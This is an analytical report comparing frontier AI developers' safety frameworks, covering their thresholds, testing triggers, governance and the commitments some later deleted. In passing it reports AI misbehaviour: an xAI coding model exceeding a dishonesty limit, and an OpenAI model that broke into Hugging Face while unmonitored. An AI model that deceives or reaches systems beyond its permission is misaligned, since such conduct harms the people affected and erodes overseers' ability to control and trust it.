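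The law also does not apply to most small developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law would therefore not explain a vague framework from a start-up such as Magic.

Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now keep separate documents for legal purposes, which is the best evidence that the law affects wording. Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's legal document less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. A company that feared fines might well keep its legal text short and make its fuller promises elsewhere. But companies may also have an innocent reason, since a document that follows the law's list of subjects is easier for regulators to check.

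Meta's behaviour is evidence that SB 53 did not strongly discourage developers from making specific commitments. In April 2026, three months after the law took effect, Meta published a framework with new numerical thresholds for hacking and two named decision-makers. Anthropic had supported the bill even though it had made more detailed commitments than any other developer, and so had more that it could break.

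Fines may still discourage companies from publishing precise limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for lacking verification, so the state may struggle to discover breaches that a company doesn't reveal. A published limit makes discovery much easier, as it did when xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty. That happened before the law took effect, but a company in the same position today would have a reason to leave out the limit, even if it could easily afford the tests.

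## Small developers and developers behind the frontier

A developer with few resources can still write specific rules, as Magic did. The start-up had about two dozen employees when it published its policy in 2024, and it had not yet released a frontier model. But one of its thresholds for hacking contains a number, which most richer companies avoid. A model crosses this threshold if it cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding previously unknown software flaws by at least a factor of ten. Magic also wrote a precise rule for when it must do the expensive testing it was putting off.

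Magic had the money for a lot of testing but was short of people. It said in August 2024 that it had raised $465 million in total. Its team of about two dozen built coding models and was unlikely to include a virologist.

### Magic's trigger

As METR quotes it, the rule applies when a Magic model solves more than 50% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops such models much further or releases them. If the tests aren't ready, Magic will halt development until they are. Its engineers must tell the company's leaders and board immediately, and a member of staff reports the latest scores to the board every quarter.

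The rule specifies the condition, the measurement, the action, the people responsible and the deadline. It requires almost no extra resources, because a company that builds coding models would run coding tests anyway. Magic postponed only the resource-intensive part until its models were good enough to need it.

The limit was also reasonable for its time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the best, lists a score of 48.8% for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of mid-2024. Magic would therefore have to act when its models roughly matched the leading models of that period. A coding score is a poor measure of a model's abilities in biology, but a company that concentrates on code would probably develop dangerous hacking abilities first.

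Magic's 50% limit is less exact than it looks. LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time, and a model's score depends on which ones it attempts and how many tries it gets. The rule, as METR quotes it, specifies neither the problems nor the number of tries. Magic's board can also raise the limit, with advice from outside experts, if evidence emerges that stronger models can spread freely without serious risk. That is sensible, since models that score 50% may eventually prove harmless, but it also gives Magic a way to avoid the limit when it becomes inconvenient.

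Magic has since come much closer to the leaders. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that a training run costing about $500,000 matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, at predicting unseen text. (A base model has finished only the first stage of training.) It also reports that a run costing about $4 million beat every open-weight base model on the same kind of measure.

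These are not LiveCodeBench scores, and base models usually do worse on coding tests than the finished models built from them. Magic could perhaps truthfully say that it has not yet passed 50%, but a finished model built on the new one almost certainly would. DeepSeek reported about 66% for its R1 model in January 2025, on a newer set of problems.

Outsiders can partly check whether Magic writes the tests it promised, because the tests have to go into its public policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed no revision of that policy as of December 2025. But the quarterly scores go to the board, so outsiders may not learn when Magic became obliged to write the tests. Magic could easily have fixed this by promising to publish each score.

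The omission matters more now than in 2024. Magic's stated goal is to build the best model for coding and "autonomous AI R&D", and its policy lists automated AI research as one of four dangers. Magic can spend $4 million on one training run, so it can presumably also afford to test the resulting model.

### G42's presumption of safety

G42 avoids unnecessary testing in a different way. It begins with preliminary tests on public and in-house benchmarks. If its model scores lower than another organisation's model known to be "definitively below" a capability threshold, G42 presumes its own model is too. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 has to investigate in depth.

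Suppose another developer's thorough testing has shown that its model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the model scores 60% on a public biology benchmark. G42 can skip the expensive tests if its own model scores 52%, but the presumption no longer applies if it scores 65%.

This rule spares a company behind the frontier a good deal of effort, because another developer has already done the difficult work. The rule also gets stricter as models improve. Several developers can no longer rule out that their best models have crossed a threshold, so those models can't be used for the comparison. G42 would have to compare its newest model with older ones that still qualify, and it would lose the presumption once its model surpassed them.

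The comparison is less reliable for specialised models. A G42 model could score below the yardstick overall and still be better at the one laboratory step where beginners usually fail. Its model could also score low because the testers didn't try hard enough, despite G42's commitments on elicitation, and G42 can't control how thoroughly the other organisation tested. There may be no suitable yardstick for AI tools that design biological molecules, and G42 acknowledges there is less research on how to test them.

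### What borrowed expertise can do

G42 released its framework on 6 February 2025, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025), four days before the Paris summit began. G42 credits both METR and SaferAI with helping to write it, so neither of the two detailed comparisons of frameworks is fully independent on G42. However, METR's comparison counts elements, which leaves little room for favouritism.

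G42 was well funded, since Microsoft had announced a $1.5 billion investment in it in April 2024, but it seems to have lacked experience, which two nonprofits were able to supply. A few knowledgeable advisers could probably close some of the gaps in other late adopters' frameworks too.

But advisers can improve a framework's text much faster than they can improve a company's practices. G42 planned to spend the first six months setting up its governance, basic security and capability definitions, and the next six expanding its safeguards and adversarial testing. The framework therefore described much that G42 had yet to build. In its press release, G42 also announced a threshold for "autonomous decision-making risks", which the company's summary of the framework lists only as a possible future addition.

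A more cynical explanation is that a promise costs little if a company will probably never have to keep it. Suppose that security strong enough to stop a state-backed theft costs $50 million, and that a company at the frontier has an 80% chance of needing it within three years, while a company far behind has a 5% chance. The promise has an expected cost of $40 million for the frontier company and $2.5 million for the one far behind, so the company far behind can promise more without taking a bigger risk.

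This objection is fair for G42's upper levels of safeguards, which apply only to highly capable models. It doesn't apply to promises that take effect regardless of what G42's models can do, such as a governance board, yearly outside audits and a yearly transparency report. The board and the audits earned G42 two of its highest scores from SaferAI, so its good result doesn't rest only on promises about a distant future. The transparency reports are a better test of G42's sincerity than its plans for level 4, because anyone can check whether G42 publishes them.

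### Naver and Cohere

Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine and had more than $7 billion in revenue in 2024. It is precise about when it tests and who decides, but it describes its safeguards only as "appropriate guardrails" that must have "proven effective", without saying what would count as proof. Naver also writes that "in theory" some systems may serve special purposes and require guardrails, and that it should not deploy these. But just before that, it allows deployment of systems whose guardrails work, so it is unclear which systems the stricter rule covers.

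More money would not close these gaps. Naver took on the expensive task of testing four times a year but left out the definitions, which cost almost nothing to write. An experienced adviser might have helped, and Naver had few examples to copy when it published its framework in 2024. That is a reasonable excuse for a first version, but it had weakened by December 2025, when METR still listed no revision.

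Cohere, which raised $500 million in July 2024, sells mainly to businesses, and its framework largely describes Cohere's current practices for these customers. The security controls include multifactor authentication, penetration tests and rewards for reporting bugs, with tighter restrictions on access to unreleased model weights. Customers may also run their own tests before launching a product, with support from Cohere. These controls are useful to customers, but they do not become stronger when a model becomes more dangerous.

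More money would probably change little here either, because Cohere doubts the evidence for some catastrophic risks. If it thinks that evidence is too immature, it has no reason to pay for tests of those risks. It could still say what evidence would change its mind. For example, it could promise to begin testing for biological risks once a careful trial showed that a rival's model helped novices make a weapon, and it would never have to run those tests if it is right about the risk.

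Cohere's view also leaves it exposed because the company relies on blocklists and filters to stop harmful outputs. These offer no protection once someone has downloaded a model's weights, and Cohere has published the weights of several models.

Money would help with only some of the main gaps in these four frameworks:

| Developer | Main gap | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Finished tests for the dangers it lists | Specialists, and money to hire them |
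| G42 | Evidence that its security meets its own standard | Money and outside testers |
| Naver | A capability threshold and a definition of effective guardrails | A better draft |
| Cohere | A plan for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction | A change of view, or a statement of what would cause one |

### METR's templates

Developers that find drafting difficult can start from a template. METR's pre-frontier template has two stages and combines ideas similar to Magic's trigger and G42's presumption.

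In the first stage, the developer treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold. The model must be behind the leading models of early 2024 on general tests. It must score well below both those models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The developer must not have given it special training on chemical or biological data. Once any condition fails, the second stage begins, with thorough tests and stronger safeguards.

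METR leaves the limits blank but supplies scores for comparison. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious developer might set its limit at 50%, run the test on each new model, and hire biologists only when a model scores close to that limit.

The second stage requires much more. The developer repeats the full tests after each fourfold increase in the effective computing power used in training, and at least every six months. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier development. An outside organisation audits its compliance every year. METR warns that even these measures may be inadequate for the companies with the most advanced models.

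A longer template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, was first based on a draft of the EU's Code of Practice. METR put it in the public domain and provided it in English, French and simplified Chinese, which should suit Mistral and the three Chinese signatories. METR (2025) replaced the version based on the draft Code that August. A November revision has a section on "similarly safe or safer models", an idea close to G42's presumption. METR also offers to advise developers directly.

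Lack of drafting skill is therefore a poor excuse for a vague framework today, though it was a better one in 2024. The pre-frontier template includes scores for o1, which OpenAI released in full in December 2024. The template thus came too late for Magic and Naver, and it gave the companies that published in February 2025 little time to use it. Since then, any developer could have written a fairly specific framework within weeks.

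Keeping the promises is harder. A developer still has to choose which scores are dangerous, and it might reasonably hesitate to adopt a rule that could stop its main project after four weeks. METR calls the templates illustrative and does not recommend them as they stand. But a small company could adopt the first stage and promise to write the second before it is needed, much as Magic did. That would take little more than running some public benchmarks.

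### The signatories without a framework

The eight signatories without a framework are not the poorest of the 20, so differences in resources don't explain who published one. IBM has more than $60 billion in annual revenue and Samsung Electronics more than $200 billion. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing AI governance instead of publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI (models that run on a phone or other product).

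If their models are well behind the frontier, a short framework such as the first stage of METR's template would have been enough to keep their promise.

Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. If it has given the AI Office a framework, as the EU Code requires, it could publish a redacted version at almost no cost.

Abu Dhabi's government backs the Technology Innovation Institute, which is in the same city as G42, so the institute had both money and a local example to follow. Zhipu AI and MiniMax each raised hundreds of millions of dollars when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their competitor DeepSeek has published a policy even though it never made the pledge.

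Limited capacity is a much better explanation for Inflection AI and 01.AI. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the company signed in Seoul. 01.AI had reportedly stopped training very large models by January 2025, a month before it joined. Both companies were withdrawing from the frontier when they made the pledge, which may be why neither kept it.

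Inflection was once able to write this kind of document. In *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, it said that its legal team and chief executive reviewed all training data and decided whether to use it. The policy probably dates from autumn 2023, when the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety practices before its AI summit. METR does not count it as a safety framework, and many of the people who could have turned it into one presumably left for Microsoft.

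Even so, neither company needed a safety team to announce that it no longer trained frontier models and would publish a framework before training them again. One employee could have written that statement in an afternoon, though it would not have fully met the pledge.

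## Well-resourced developers whose frameworks stayed vague or changed

Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI removed both numerical limits from its safety framework. It had already published them twice, so it knew how to write them. A deletion is therefore better evidence about a company's motives than an omission, which a shortage of staff or knowledge can often explain.

Even a well-resourced company may have deleted a promise because it couldn't keep it. For example, a developer might promise to test every model with human volunteers, then find that each trial takes longer than the gap between its models. Removing that promise may be an honest admission. The developer would not have this excuse for removing the name of the committee that approves launches, because that promise is easy to keep. We should therefore ask how hard a deleted promise would have been to keep, whether the company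 explained the change, and whether it replaced the promise with something equally checkable.

This test is a slightly unfair way to rank companies, because Anthropic has far more commitments it could delete than Cohere, which never promised much.

### xAI's four texts

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and revised it in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that in the first revision xAI changed "would" to "may" and dropped its promise of outside testing. In August, xAI used "may" for all four steps it listed for an emergency: notifying the police, closing user accounts, shutting down the system and reviewing what went wrong.

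The draft also had thresholds for hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded them, and that the August text left them out. The timing suggests that xAI may have dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them. A more charitable explanation is that xAI had set them too low, since outside testers still rated its models below a human professional, but in that case xAI could have raised them instead.

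The December text was slightly more specific than the August one. xAI (2025) published it two days before California's SB 53 took effect and wrote it to comply with that law. It kept both numerical limits and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100 deaths. It also assigned xAI's "risk owners" to audit whether the company followed the framework. So the prospect of fines did not immediately stop xAI from publishing numbers.

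The numbers disappeared six months later. The current text, xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June and contains no numerical risk limits.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry queries answered | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure |
| Dishonesty rate on the MASK test | Below 1 in 2 | Below 1 in 2 | No figure |
| Named tests of dangerous knowledge or skill | Four | Four | None |
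| Steps towards a weapon that xAI tries to block | Listed in detail | Listed in detail | Mentioned but not listed |
| Protection against theft | Enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" | The same | A separate goal that names the attackers |
| Full risk assessment | No schedule | No schedule | At least once a year |
| Condition for further development | None | None | Risks must be "acceptable" |

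Suppose xAI's next model answers 8% of restricted queries. In December, anyone who learned this could have said that xAI must not release the model. Now they would have to ask xAI whether it considers the risk acceptable.

The June text does have some improvements. xAI added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers, and it may run extra tests after a serious incident or a major update. xAI also removed a passage that allowed a release's benefits to outweigh a risk that a benchmark had identified.

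For hacking, xAI relied in December on its basic refusal policy because its models were weaker than a professional hacker. By June, it had evidently noticed that this reasoning no longer held. It acknowledged that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift", and it described refusal training, filters and monitoring aimed at cyberattacks. But it still did not say what level of hacking ability would require stronger protection.

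xAI's general explanation is that it expects to change its approach as it gains experience, and that it regularly checks whether its benchmarks are adequate. That would be a good reason to replace a poor test, and MASK was a poor test of whether xAI might lose control of a model. It doesn't explain removing every number. Hiding the list of blocked steps is easier to defend, because attackers could use it to look for gaps in the filters.

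xAI could have kept its limit on restricted queries with little effort, since it had already built the test with SecureBio. Keeping the MASK limit might have delayed some releases, because Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded that limit within about a week of xAI publishing it. A lack of resources doesn't seem to explain why xAI didn't keep either limit. Most likely, xAI preferred to decide on each release without a published number that others could use to criticize it.

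#### How closely xAI follows the EU Code

xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and it cites that chapter as the source of some of its terms. Its rule for going ahead with a model is nearly identical to Measure 4.2 of the Code.

| | Measure 4.2 of the Code | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the company can proceed | Only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable | The same rule in almost the same words |
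| What it must do first if they are not | Take "appropriate measures" so that risks are and will remain acceptable | The same, "in all scenarios" |
| What those measures include | It "will" withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment | It "may" limit features to trusted users, vary controls by type of user or repeat the assessment |

Both texts even use the phrase "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use", which few people would write independently. The main difference, in the last row, is that the Code's list is mandatory and includes withdrawing a model, whereas xAI's is optional and leaves withdrawal out.

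Copying a legal rule isn't necessarily evasive, and the borrowed sentence gives xAI a condition for halting development, which it didn't have before. But the Code leaves each company to define "acceptable" through measurable risk tiers. xAI mentions "risk tiers" without describing any, so readers can't tell what level of risk it considers acceptable.

OpenAI's legal framework shows that a company can follow the Code's outline and still give details. It shares several headings with xAI's, including one on determining whether risks are acceptable, but adds a section with tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. xAI may have given the EU's AI Office a fuller version. If so, regulators can check its promises better than the public can.

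### Meta's second framework

Meta has mostly moved in the opposite direction. Its first framework, Meta (2025), covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons and had no numerical thresholds. In April 2026, Meta renamed the framework and rewrote much of it.

| | Version 1.1 (2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
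| How much a model must help | "Uniquely enable" a threat scenario | "Substantially contribute" to one |
| Type of network in the main hacking scenario | Fully patched, with the best available protection | Protection typical for that kind of network |
| Numerical criteria | None | Several, mostly as examples |
| Who decides on a release | "A leadership team" | Two named officers |
| Public reporting | Model cards and research papers | A preparedness report with each major release |

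Several of these changes make the framework stricter as well as more specific. Meta lowered the threshold for how much a model must help and broadened its main hacking scenario. In version 1.1, that scenario applied only if a model could break into an exceptionally well-defended network, although most real networks are easier targets.

Meta also closed a gap in its framework's coverage. Version 1.1's list of definitions limited frontier AI to models that "exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this would have exempted any Meta model slightly behind the best rival, though the introduction said "match or exceed". Version 2 also covers any new model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's own earlier ones.

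For loss of control, Meta starts with fairly simple tests, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. A model that passes any of them goes on to harder tests. Meta's example of acceptable results for such a model is a score of at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Meta adopted this limit based on MASK less than three months before xAI dropped its own. Meta's limit is no more demanding than xAI's was, but it applies only to models that have reached a certain level of ability, which makes more sense.

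Meta suggests how to tell whether AI progress is accelerating. It would look for models that reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release, in several fields and on at least two recent benchmarks in each. Outsiders could check much of this.

#### Why Meta could not do this in 2025

Meta's stated reason for leaving numbers out of version 1.1, given in a footnote, was that the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust" to provide definitive measures of uplift. For biological weapons, this was probably right.

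The state of the science was a less convincing explanation for the missing numbers on hacking. Meta's current threshold uses simple challenges of the kind found in Cybench, a 2024 benchmark, so Meta could have set a pass mark that year. By 2026, it was willing to publish provisional numbers and promise to revise them, which it could do without definitive measures. The missing numbers therefore reflected Meta's caution at least as much as the state of the science.

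Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains the new framework by saying that more capable models need an approach to safety that scales with them. The timing fits this explanation, because Meta published the framework alongside its report on Muse Spark, a model it had rated "high" risk before safeguards. A developer with a potentially dangerous model has more reason to work out the details than one trying to meet a summit deadline.

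#### Whether the promise to stop survived

Meta's promise to stop is now conditional. According to the change log, the measure for critical models went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and developers can now proceed at every level if safeguards are sufficient. Meta gives no reason for this change in the log and doesn't mention it in its announcement.

The old promise was weaker than it sounded, though, because it applied only if Meta could not reduce the risk, and it let Meta resume development once it had "identified" adequate safeguards. Under version 2, safeguards for a critical model must be "defined, implemented and validated" before development continues. This is a stricter condition, because a company can identify a safeguard without showing that it works.

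Version 1.1 of Meta's framework also included an unusual step that could lower a model's risk level. If the model could carry out a threat scenario but other obstacles to a catastrophe remained, Meta would add those obstacles to the framework as new scenarios and assess the model again. Meta has since removed this step.

On the other hand, the earlier wording, "stop development", was plainer, and the looser phrase "acceptable levels" elsewhere in version 2 lets Meta argue about which condition applies. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers therefore had some reason to count the change as a retreat. But the rules for resuming work are now somewhat clearer to a careful reader, and Meta could have kept both "stop" and the stricter condition.

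### Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

We can learn little from the deletion test about Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, because they made few specific promises that they could later remove. In its December 2025 comparison, METR still used the texts that Amazon and Microsoft had published that February, so neither company seems to have made a major revision in the first ten months. Any of the three may have revised its framework in 2026.

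These developers' 2025 frameworks left several points about decision authority unclear, such as whether Nvidia's risk teams could stop a launch and what Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer does. The developers could have settled each point in a sentence or two, and none depends on the science of evaluation.

All three companies employ people who could have settled the details their frameworks left vague. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, evidently know how to write commitments with a measurement, a limit and a consequence when customers demand them. Both promise their cloud customers a minimum percentage of uptime and give them credits when uptime falls below it.

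One likely reason some well-resourced developers' frameworks stayed vague is that compliance departments concentrate on rules that someone enforces. Nobody could fine a company for a weak response to the Seoul commitments, and the deadline was close. A large legal team may also make a voluntary document vaguer, because each reviewer has a reason to soften its promises and nobody has the job of making them firmer.

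These companies also depend less on their own frontier models. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power and access to other developers' models. Their executives could reasonably have treated the framework as a minor project. That would explain the lack of effort, but they would still have chosen to spend their time on other work.

Microsoft's wish for flexibility may explain its qualitative thresholds, but not an unclear job description.

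If these frameworks are vague mainly because enforcement is weak, they should become more specific as enforcement strengthens. Amazon and Microsoft have signed the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers. But they might add schedules and formal conditions without publishing any numbers, as xAI did.

### Deletions by the early developers

The three safety-adjacent developers have deleted specific promises too. They generally had more to delete, and their reasons vary a good deal in quality.

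#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind fails the test most clearly in this group because it named its councils in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, and dropped the names in version 3.0 that September. Even if it had reorganised its councils, it could have named the new ones.

Google DeepMind also gave up a testing schedule. In its first framework, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.0 has no fixed interval. Naver, a late adopter, has kept a very similar schedule that it probably borrowed from Google DeepMind, so its rule is now more specific than Google DeepMind's.

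That schedule took work to keep, and more frequent tests are not always better. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Google DeepMind may have had the same experience, but it could have chosen a longer interval, as Anthropic did.

The company presented version 3.0 as its most comprehensive approach so far. That version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded the discussion of misalignment, but this broader coverage doesn't explain the lost detail.

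#### Anthropic

METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, the policy had been what Anthropic called a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the current split between company plans and industry recommendations.

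In a long explanation of the change, Anthropic said the old policy had worked in some respects, because complying with it had pushed staff to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But it gave three reasons why the policy would not work at higher levels of capability.

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.
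- Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade them to require safeguards from everyone, but politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. RAND describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

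The third reason is the only one about capacity, and it is valid as far as it goes. A company can't promise to defend its models against a major state's best hackers if nobody knows how. But the old policy already covered that situation, because Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which any company can do. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise, but it no longer thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

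Anthropic may have been right, if less careful rivals would have carried on. But that argument is about whether the promise was wise, and Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

Ambiguous tests also support a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, and it could have written that rule into the policy. Ambiguity did make it harder to persuade others, as Anthropic says, but that is a reason to doubt that rivals will follow, so it belongs with the argument about competition.

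Anthropic says it considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because readers can see what it gave up, which vague definitions would have hidden. It also changed the policy before its models reached those levels. However, a promise to pause is meant to hold when pausing becomes expensive, so it is of little use if the company can withdraw it as that moment approaches.

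The policy's change log contains smaller examples. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next safety level before reaching it. In May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 security standard into effect, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that people seeking a weapon would more likely use a jailbreak than stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. This is plausible, but loosening a standard just before having to meet it looks suspicious.

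Version 3 also added specific promises about the regular risk reports. Anthropic must disclose where it has removed information from them, and outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. In version 3.4, Anthropic also promises that reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how it treated them. None of the twelve companies made such a promise in the texts that SaferAI scored. A full review is required only if a report covers "highly capable" models and the public version leaves out important information, but Anthropic's trustees can request one at other times.

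The current policy therefore makes it easier than before to predict what Anthropic will publish, but harder to predict whether it will stop a dangerous project.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, though by less than the new risk ratings suggest. It had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune reported, but would now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. The old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new ratings describe a model's abilities before safeguards. A model's rating could therefore rise from "medium" to "high" without the model becoming more dangerous.

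OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disagreed, pointing out that the sections on safeguards did not say how confident OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. But the critique found the new framework clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company.

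OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. Its first framework had a critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that ran against their interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would rely on terms of service and monitoring instead. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revised framework, calls this reasoning unconvincing. It reports that OpenAI's own o3 model, when asked to judge the argument, recommended restoring persuasion, at least as a subject for research.

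OpenAI had chosen to drop a similar risk, but the law seems to have led it to include harmful manipulation in its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation. xAI added harmful manipulation a month later and cited the EU Code for the term.

OpenAI began another revision in August 2026, and this time a lack of knowledge was clearly part of the reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company as saying that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has plenty of money and some of the best researchers in the field,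 so better funding would not have prevented this mistake.

OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover safeguards during training and deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described its safeguards at each stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and monitoring from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. But neither document is a new framework, and version 2 still appears to be in force. OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its written commitments, so it could drop much of this work without breaking them.

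### Whether the gap has narrowed

Early and late adopters have moved closer on some subjects, for different reasons. Their promises to stop have converged mainly because Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment, while xAI adopted the EU Code's general condition. Meta has improved its thresholds and its naming of decision-makers enough to match or overtake some early adopters. On numbers, xAI has moved further away from the early adopters.

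Comparing group averages would probably exaggerate the effect of falling scores among the early developers, because there are fewer of them. In SaferAI's results, the three early developers average 29% and the nine late adopters average 16%. If a new assessment raised Meta's score by nine points and lowered Anthropic's by nine, the late adopters' average would rise by one point and the early developers' would fall by three. The gap would shrink from 13 points to nine, and Anthropic's lower score would account for three points of that change.

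No one has rescored all twelve companies on their current texts, so the current figures could be quite different. All three early developers still rank ahead of Meta and xAI in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades, though the reviewers had not seen xAI's June text. For most of the other late adopters, the latest detailed comparisons use texts from 2025 or earlier, so there is little evidence that the group as a whole has improved.
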